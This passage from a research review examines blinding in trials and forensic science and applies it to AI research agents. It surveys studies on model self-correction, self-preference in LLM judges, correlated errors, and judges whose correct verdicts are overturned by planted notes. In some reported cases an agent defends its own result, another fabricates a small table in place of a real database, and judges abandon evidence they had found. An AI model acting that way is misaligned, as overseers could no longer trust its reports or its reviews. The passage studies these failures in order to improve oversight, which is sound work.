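2. The committee agrees on one interpretation that assumes A received the treatment and another that assumes B did.
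3. The members record both interpretations, agree to make no more changes, and sign the document.
4. The statistician reveals which group is which, and the committee uses the matching interpretation in its paper.

The idea came from the Danish physician Peter Gøtzsche, who proposed in 1996 that researchers write two complete papers. Members of Järvinen's group tried this in 2004, but having every co-author comment on two versions of each draft was so laborious that they never did it again. A committee used the shorter procedure for SPRINT, a trial of two ways to repair a broken shinbone with a metal nail, and it took only slightly longer than ordinary interpretation.

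The same researchers used it again in FIDELITY, a Finnish trial that compared surgery for damaged knee cartilage with a sham operation. At 12 months the two groups had virtually the same results, so the conclusion was the same whichever group had received surgery. At two months the groups showed some differences in knee symptoms and in pain after exercise, which the committee dismissed. An investigator from outside the trial then read both interpretations and suggested that the committee might have wanted to show that the surgery had no benefit.

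Masking the group labels could not prevent that bias. It hid which group did better but not whether the groups differed, so a committee that wants to find no difference can still dismiss any difference it sees. For the same reason, masked labels would not have stopped the AI agent from defending its own negative result about detecting slips.

The criticism led the FIDELITY researchers to re-examine the data. They noticed that the groups had already differed at the start of the trial, and when they adjusted for this, the apparent benefit at two months disappeared. The correction was sensible, but it supported the conclusion the reviewer suspected them of preferring. They made it after submitting the first version of the paper, when they already knew which group was which. Järvinen and colleagues themselves recommend labeling such late changes as exploratory.

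The paper's title claims that blind interpretation works "effectively", but the evidence is the researchers' experience with two trials. They did not compare committees with and without the procedure, so these trials cannot show how much bias the procedure removes.

The *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up assessments* tightened FIDELITY's rules. The statistician analyses the data with the true labels and gives the committee masked results. The statistician, a principal investigator and the research coordinator worked on the trial's earlier analyses, so they take no active part in the interpretation meeting.

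Unlike MAIA's summarizer, which sees little more than the pictures, the committee knows the hypothesis and the design of the trial, so it can recognize an unreliable measurement or an unfair comparison. The committee also writes the conclusion while it is still blind, whereas in MAIA the agent that proposed the hypothesis writes it.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Someone working blind sometimes needs information that could also bias them. Forensic scientists have this problem when they compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. Crime scene samples are often incomplete or contain DNA from several people, so the examiner has to judge which signals are real. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's profile may accept a faint signal that matches it and dismiss one that doesn't.

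Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed a solution in *Sequential Unmasking*. The examiner interprets the crime scene sample first, without the suspect's profile. A case manager, who knows the details of the case, decides what to test and how, and keeps irrelevant information from the examiner. Whether the suspect has confessed, for example, doesn't affect which signals are in the sample. The material the sample was found on can be relevant because it may determine how to extract the DNA, so the case manager can take it into account.

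Laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when the police have no suspect and search a DNA database. Krane and colleagues use these cases to show that the procedure is practical, but their letter is a proposal, and they do not measure how many errors the procedure would prevent.

A later version, linear sequential unmasking, also sets limits on how examiners can revise their interpretation after seeing the suspect's profile. Before seeing it, they record their first interpretation and how confident they are in it. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, presents a worksheet that helps laboratories use an expanded version of the method in casework.

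The same approach could let a separate summarizer judge whether an experiment was a fair test, which requires access to the hypothesis. The summarizer would first describe the results without the hypothesis, and the software would store that description. The summarizer would then receive the hypothesis and the code, and assess the experiment. Anyone could compare the description with the assessment to see whether the summarizer's account of the results changed after it received the hypothesis.

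### What makes a blind work

Blinding protects only the stages of a study where it is used. *Reporting animal research*, which explains a widely used set of guidelines, asks researchers to state who knew the treatment assignments during allocation, the experiment, outcome assessment and data analysis. It warns that blinding may require extra staff. An extra model instance is much cheaper, but it still has to be blind at the stage where the bias enters.

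The person at risk of bias should not decide when to use blinding. The Fermilab clock's secret setting was in place before each run began, and analysts could not choose to work without it. People rarely notice their own bias, so a researcher who has the choice will tend to skip blinding when a result looks obviously right. MAIA has this weakness because the agent decides when to call its summarizer.

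Someone other than the people being blinded should also hold the key (the information that removes the blind). At Fermilab two outsiders held it, in blind interpretation the statistician does, and in forensic work the case manager does. The software offsets at Fermilab gave weaker protection on their own because the same phrase always produced the same offset. A team that wanted to cheat could presumably have worked out its own offset, though the locked clock made this pointless.

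The material being assessed can also reveal which treatment was given. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which supposedly blind assessors could clearly tell who had received the treatment, for example because an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in it. An AI agent's file names, chart titles and choice of images can similarly reveal its hypothesis. The software or someone else should remove these clues, since the agent may not recognize them.

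Finally, the reader must commit to a judgement before anyone reveals the key. The Fermilab teams completed their analyses, the FIDELITY committee signed its interpretations, and forensic examiners record what they see in the sample. Without such a record, a reader can reinterpret the evidence after learning the answer, and no one can tell. MAIA's agent has its hypotheses in context when it first reads a summary, so there is no earlier judgement to compare with its conclusion.

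## Can a model correct its own reading, and does a fresh context help?

Models can correct some of their own mistakes, and a fresh context helps when the conversation contains an error that would otherwise carry over. But in an experiment that directly compared review in a fresh session with a single review in the original session, the fresh session was not reliably better. A fresh instance also does worse when it needs facts from the original conversation.

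### What changes when the history goes

When an agent interprets a result, the chance that it gets the interpretation right is

P(correct reading | results, history, weights)

The vertical bar means "given". The results are the numbers, charts or pictures from the experiment. The history is everything else in the agent's context, including its hypothesis, its earlier conclusions and any notes about measurements that failed. A fresh instance has the same weights. If it receives only the results, the chance is

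P(correct reading | results, weights)

A fresh context helps if the second probability is higher. It can't correct an error that comes from the weights. It also removes the whole history, including useful notes as well as the hypothesis.

Which probability is higher depends on the task. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compares them in conversations where the user reveals a problem one piece at a time. Models tend to guess the missing details, and the guesses stay in the context after the user has supplied the real details. On 107 database problems, GPT-5.4 mini was right 56 per cent of the time with the full conversation and 69 per cent when the software removed the model's earlier replies.

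The same paper reports the opposite result for customer service agents that used software tools to diagnose telephone faults. Three models succeeded in 68 to 79 per cent of tasks when they had their full history, but in none when their own earlier messages were removed. Those messages held the diagnostic results, so without them the agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

### Correction within the same conversation

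Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes ended up with worse answers. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own work led to successful correction on general tasks. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for it, or on tasks unusually well suited to it.

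A research agent may not meet the first condition, even though an experiment is a kind of outside feedback. The agent has to interpret the experiment, and a biased interpretation makes the feedback unreliable.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, check their own work. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined these checks in eight models, mostly on mathematics. More than 90 per cent of the checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures partly reflect how often the first answer was already right and needed no correction.

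*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that a model makes after a visible error, such as a contradiction, from those it makes when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind, while ordinary models made almost none. An agent that misreads an ambiguous chart may never encounter a contradiction, so it would need to correct itself without one.

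Other results are more encouraging. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models, including some not specifically trained for long reasoning, often corrected them. But a stronger model does not necessarily fix a larger share of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the errors a stronger model still makes are harder to fix.

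An error may still influence a model that has recognized it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. For most of the open-weight models, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It still fell substantially when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong.

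The strongest models were much less affected. On one set of 21 competition problems, a single wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 59 to 21 per cent and GPT-5's from 91 to 85 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues studied how wrong solutions influenced the models, using a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each attempt is a sequence of arithmetic steps, so the researchers could measure how much two attempts differed. Models that had seen a wrong attempt produced answers more similar in structure to that attempt, even though they were solving the puzzle afresh.

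GPT-OSS-20B also became gradually less accurate when it repeatedly revised its answer. Accuracy rose when it instead answered several times independently and the researchers took the most common answer. These experiments mostly show what happens when the context contains incorrect solutions. Correct solutions in the context generally helped.

Something similar seems to happen in medicine, where agents receive information in stages. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models and found 323 cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right. In 66 per cent of them, the diagnosis was still not fully correct after two more rounds of data. Attachment to the first answer could explain this, but some of the cases may just have been difficult. About half of the diagnoses that started out correct also got worse, mostly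 because the model failed to identify the precise subtype.

*RealICU* (2026) gives more direct evidence from agents that follow intensive-care patients. These agents store their own insights and keep about six hypotheses per patient. When the researchers removed the stored insights from one agent, its score for recommending suitable actions rose from 0.526 to 0.601. The insights had biased it towards emergency treatments even when the current evidence was weak.

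Seeing more of the work doesn't always help a model judge it better. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Prompts that told the model to look for bugs produced the most realistic estimates, and this change needs no fresh context.

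### The same error from a different source

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better or because the error is in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − P(correct answer | error in model's reply) / P(correct answer | same error in user's message)

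A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 56 per cent of errors in the user's message but only 36 per cent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of about 35 per cent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they recovered slightly more often from errors in their own replies.

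Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without a fresh context, also reduced the blind spot, by 89 per cent on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contains few examples of a model correcting itself. Extra training on such examples reduced it by 76 per cent in one model.

The benefit was also much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui put models' own uncorrected errors in the user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. Some of the errors they missed probably came from gaps in their knowledge, which a fresh instance would share.

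Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model keeps an answer because the answer is its own. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then chose again. In some trials it could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

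Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13 per cent of trials when that answer was visible and 33 per cent when it was hidden. The difference almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model: Gemma changed the answer in 33 per cent of trials when it was visible and 31 per cent when it was hidden. Gemma therefore kept its first answer more often because the conversation presented that answer as Gemma's own.

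The same experiment suggests a risk in consulting a separate summarizer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify if the advice contradicted that answer, but about 1.1 times as far if the advice agreed. An agent might give up a correct hypothesis because of a mistaken summary. Kumaran and colleagues used short factual questions and models from 2024 and 2025, so a current research agent reading a detailed summary may respond differently.

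Changing the label on earlier work probably does not remove its influence on its own. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, wrong solutions lowered accuracy even though most of the 11 models had not written them. The solutions came from three open-weight models per task. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, relabelling unproductive search steps made no detectable difference.

### Review in the same session and in a fresh one

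Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared a model's reviews of its own work with and without the original conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. The model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. One condition was a second review in the original session, which tests whether reviewing twice helps by itself.

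In the table, precision is the share of reported errors that matched a planted one, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second, same session | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
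| Fresh session with request | Original request and finished piece | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | Finished piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh session did better than the second review in the original session, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). But the second review was worse than the first, so beating it is only weak evidence that a fresh context helps. A single review in the original session is the closer comparison, because the fresh session also involved only one review. Those two differed by 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

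The results also varied a lot between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2 per cent in the first run, then 25.0 and 23.7, and ranked first only once, in the first run. Song excluded one run of the single same-session review because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage over the single review statistically significant.

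The comparison is harder to interpret because many of the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English, while the original sessions continued in Korean. The model may review better in English, but the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct findings written in English.

A follow-up, Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), examined whether the fresh sessions caught different errors from same-session reviews. On average, a fresh review and a same-session review both found about 60 per cent of the errors that either one found. This overlap was 52 per cent for two fresh reviews and 62 per cent for two same-session reviews. Removing the conversation therefore seems to have changed little about which errors the model noticed.

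The experiment may underestimate the benefit of a fresh context for research agents. Separate sessions added the errors after the model had written the pieces, so the original conversation would have contained no argument for those errors. An agent that has misread a chart may have several paragraphs in its context defending the misreading, and Song did not test the effect of removing such paragraphs.

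### Keeping the history out

Telling a model to ignore the history is a weak substitute for removing it. In the software described in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a separate instance reads only the user's messages and works out what the user wants. Another step then compares the assistant's work with that account, which is the same order as in sequential unmasking.

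When the researchers let the first step see the assistant's messages too, accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent on mathematics, from 53 to 11 per cent on code and from 32 to 8 per cent on database problems. On mathematics and code, this was worse than having no separate instance at all. Telling the instance to rely only on the user's requirements did not restore accuracy to its earlier level. These were single runs on problems chosen for their difficulty, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain, but they are large. MAIA also relies on an instruction, to describe images without influence from earlier hypotheses, and so has the same weakness.

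A faithful summary of the history doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers had another instance condense each conversation while preserving its content. On the 107 database problems, accuracy with these summaries was 48 to 53 per cent, no better than the 56 per cent with the full conversation. None of 340 summaries flagged an assistant error. This is another reason to give a separate summarizer the raw data instead of the agent's notes.

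### What a fresh instance loses

A fresh instance may not know how the instrument behaves, which earlier attempts failed, or why a result may be unreliable. Suppose a temperature chart has a sharp spike because someone restarted the heater, and the agent recorded this in its log. A summarizer that sees only the chart may report the spike as the main finding. MAIA's summarizer needs little of this knowledge to describe a picture, so it loses less from a fresh context than a summarizer that has to judge whether a measurement is sound.

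The loss outweighs the gain when too many results depend on the missing information. Let *s* be the share of results that a reader can interpret without the history. A fresh instance is more accurate overall if

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* > *c*

where *a* is its accuracy on those results, *b* its accuracy on the others, and *c* the original agent's accuracy on all of them. Suppose the agent is right 70 per cent of the time, and the fresh instance is right 85 per cent of the time when it has all it needs and 20 per cent when it doesn't. The fresh instance is then better only if at least 77 per cent of the results need no history. If a short note about the instrument raises 20 per cent to 60, the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

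In ordinary conversations, much of the history is unnecessary. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36 per cent of users' later messages made sense on their own. Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often preserved or improved the quality of its answers, as judged by GPT-5. Deleting the whole conversation, including the user's messages, made the answers much worse.

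Research on coding agents gives a better idea of what to keep from a failed attempt. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compared writing a new solution with repairing the part of the old one that tests had identified as faulty. In 43 cases only one of the two methods worked, and in 40 of them it was the new solution. But *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) found that restarting an agent with nothing from its failed attempt hardly helped, raising its success rate from 66.6 to 66.8 per cent. The rate rose to 71.8 per cent when the agent could use the earlier code changes but not see the old conversation. The system presented those changes as optional and unverified.

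Earlier reasoning can also be worth keeping. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that passing it from one stage of correction to the next improved results for models that could reliably verify their work.

Hiding an earlier mistake can hurt later work when the mistake's effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after the agents had entered a wrong value in a planning task, then let another model continue. When the history included a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, the new model got 66 per cent of the next entries right, compared with 51 per cent after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, the score fell from 50 to 44 per cent,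 because the wrong value was still in the plan.

Similarly, a summarizer working on experimental data needs to be told if a sensor failed or an image edit went wrong, but not what the agent expected to find. The agent is a poor choice to report these faults, since it might mention only those that explain away results it didn't expect. Instead, developers could describe the instrument before the project starts, and the software could attach every error message automatically.

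## Does a second instance share the first one's errors and preferences?

A second instance of the same model shares many of the first one's errors, because both have the same weights. It may also favour the model's own output, though recent measurements suggest this preference is much weaker than early studies implied. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes too, so a summarizer's accuracy probably matters more than its model family.

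### How researchers measure self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied it with summaries of news articles. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each wrote summaries, then compared their own with summaries by the other models and by people. The prompts did not reveal who had written the other summary.

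Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Swapping the order reversed Llama 2's choice in 89 per cent of comparisons and GPT-4's in 25 per cent.

If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.7, then GPT-3.5, judging by the same standard, would prefer its own with a probability of 0.3, and the two self-preference probabilities would add up to 1. In the experiment, they added up to more than 1 for every pair of models. This could be bias, but each model might also judge summaries by a different standard and write to meet it.

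Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could already pick out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, the models' self-preference rose roughly in proportion to their accuracy. They also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

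### Bias or better answers?

A model acting as a judge should score its own answers higher when they are better than other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments and counts only the excess as bias.

Difficult questions cause another problem. A model that got a question wrong is also likely to be bad at judging answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer more or less by guesswork. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse:

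self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answer with an average probability of 35.5 per cent, only 0.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong answer with a probability of 62 per cent, 19.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how readily a model picks other models' wrong answers accounted for about 90 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

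Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news summary experiment. With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own summary when it was worse than to pick another model's worse summary. The early finding was therefore not reproduced on the same kind of data, although these samples were small and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse.

Authorship labels can still bias a model's judgments. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints. Models had selected each set from a shared list, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen it. Self-preference disappeared when the researchers hid the authorship. When they added labels, the judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, regardless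 of which model had selected them.

Results for recent judges are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the rest of the panel did. A judge whose medical opinions differ from the panel's would do this even if it had no bias towards its own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrated their own answers by as much as 38 per cent while others overrated theirs by as much as 90 per cent. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), an Anthropic judge assessed scientific reviews from a system built on Claude Opus 4.7 slightly less favourably than other companies' judges did.

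Self-preference matters most when the second instance grades a conclusion. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that the reviewer in an AI research system usually comes from the same model family as the author, so it may be grading text much like its own. A summarizer has no such text to favour if it receives only measurements, but it does if the software also passes it the agent's notes or asks it whether the agent's conclusion is right.

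### How often models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are a bigger problem for a summarizer, because they can affect a plain description of data. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70 to 90 per cent of similar errors of its own.

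When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answer and had it answer the question again, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79 per cent of cases. The most likely explanation is that the model misreads an image the same way twice. A summarizer with the agent's weights is in much the same position. However, the study tested small models on a specialized task, and stronger models may repeat fewer errors on ordinary charts.

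A more specific question helped. Models accepted about 73 per cent of wrong answers in an ordinary check and 59 per cent when they described the image before seeing the proposed answer. The researchers' own method, MirageCheck, reduced this to 40 per cent. It works as follows:

1. A fresh instance answers the question without seeing the original answer.
2. The model finds a visual detail that would distinguish the two answers, such as which side of the body an abnormality is on.
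3. Another fresh instance looks for that detail without seeing either answer.
4. The model checks which answer the recorded observation supports, and keeps the original only if the observation supports it.

A separate summarizer might do better with a neutral, specific question than with a general request to describe the results. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a second instance of the same model can catch errors if it has a narrower task or gathers new evidence.

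Different models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the first set and 42 per cent in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 33 and 13 per cent of the time.

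After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 points more often in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just because both are right:

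similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Nine models then judged answers from other models without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Shared errors could explain this without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer correct whichever model wrote it. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

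Asking many models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

### What two judges miss together

Suppose two judges each make errors at rate *e*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is

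P(both err) = *e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the results are as follows.

| Correlation *r* | Both judges wrong | First judge's errors that the second also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

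If two judges both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error. When *r* = 1, the second judge is useless as a check on the first.

This *r* is not the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues measured, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured *r* itself and found an average of 0.39 among nine judges, with a range from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as *k* correlated ones:

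effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The correlation can be higher in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

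Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models about a claim and its opposite separately, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, both have made an error. After correction for a tendency to answer "yes", this check detected 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in models' answers, depending on the dataset. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

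### A judge that gathers its own evidence

A second instance can also take on the first one's error by reading its conclusion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown and colleagues tested whether access to evidence prevents this. Their AI judges had to decide whether another agent had completed a task, such as moving records into a database or fixing a software bug. The judges could see everything the agent had done, and they could run code, query databases and inspect files.

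Each judge assessed about 980 cases three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict for each case. They then repeated this with a note in the prompt that contradicted that verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it met all the requirements, or that it did not. Automatic tests supplied the correct answers.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned by the note | Accuracy with the note |
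|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 62.8% |

The last column includes wrong verdicts that the note corrected. Sonnet 4.6 lost 78 correct verdicts and gained 81, so its accuracy hardly changed. Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy without the note and the lowest with it. The share of correct verdicts lost also varied between tasks, from 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 on software bugs to 77 per cent for Qwen3-235B on databases.

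A weaker note, which said only that the writer had skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete, still overturned 11 per cent of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31 per cent for the expert's note. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, notes that named specific faults had the most influence when they came from a supposed expert and the least when they came from another AI judge, but even the AI judge's notes had a substantial effect.

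The Claude judges usually found the right evidence and then disregarded it. In about 75 per cent of the cases where Opus 4.7 abandoned a correct verdict, it had reached the right conclusion during its investigation. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, then failed the work because the expert had failed it. A better description would not have helped, as with the agent that submitted isopropyl ester.

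In other cases the note changed what the judge looked for. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge compared the two and rated the work 25 per cent complete. With a note that the work was complete, it never checked the real tables and rated the work 95 per cent complete.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet 4.6. The most effective was a one-line instruction telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With this instruction, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18 to 5 per cent, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30 to 12 per cent. Giving the judge written lessons from its past runs reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned to 8 per cent. Requiring the judge to cite evidence,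 or having a second pass check any verdict of failure, reduced that share only to 16 per cent. The researchers wrote the best two remedies knowing what kind of note to expect, so these may work less well against other influences.

The researchers argue against hiding earlier opinions from a judge altogether, because about a third of the helpful changes came from a check that the judge had previously skipped. But three of the four judges were more accurate in the runs without the note, which were in effect blind. This comparison is somewhat biased towards blinding, because the note always contradicted the judge's first verdict and was therefore usually wrong. A competent agent's hypothesis would be right more often, and a judge might gain more from reading it. Sequential unmasking, as used in forensic science, could preserve some of that benefit, but the researchers did not test it.

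### Does a summarizer from another model family do better?

A summarizer from another family will probably do slightly better than a second copy if it reads the data equally well. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether it treated a claim as true. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families, with an average *r* of 0.26, compared with 0.36 in pairs from the same family. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time when they came from different families and 9.8 per cent when they came from the same one. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they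 came from the same family.

Under the two-judge formula, if both judges are wrong 20 per cent of the time, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both get wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but using a second judge that is wrong only 10 per cent of the time reduces it to 6.3 per cent.

Song's test with planted errors provides a more direct comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1 per cent when it saw only the finished piece, compared with 28.6 per cent for a fresh Claude session, but the difference was not statistically significant. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57 per cent of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 43 per cent. The two models noticed partly different things, but two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

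Another model can also add its own errors. In Song's experiment, some of the reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, such as claiming that a real tool did not exist. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude in either setting.

Jin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using a different model. Their judges were much more likely to accept their own misreadings of an image than other models' errors. MAIA's summarizer also reads images, so a different model might help it more than the results on true-or-false claims suggest. But some errors are hard for every model to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check advanced mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers built on models from OpenAI, Google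 and Anthropic overlapped in their criticisms of scientific papers far more than human reviewers did.

None of these experiments compares a second copy with another model as a blind summarizer of an agent's results. SAIA used a different company's model for its descriptions, but its developers did not measure the effect of that choice. Developers could test both candidates for their own system by giving them charts or images whose content is already known, then comparing how often each is wrong and how often it is wrong in the same cases as the agent.

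## Is debate between instances better than one blind reader?

Debate is probably no better than a blind reader at describing results, but an opponent who knows the hypothesis can find faults in an experiment that a blind reader can't. The evidence is indirect because the main tests compare debate with voting, a single adviser or an unaided model, not with a blind reader.

### How a debate runs

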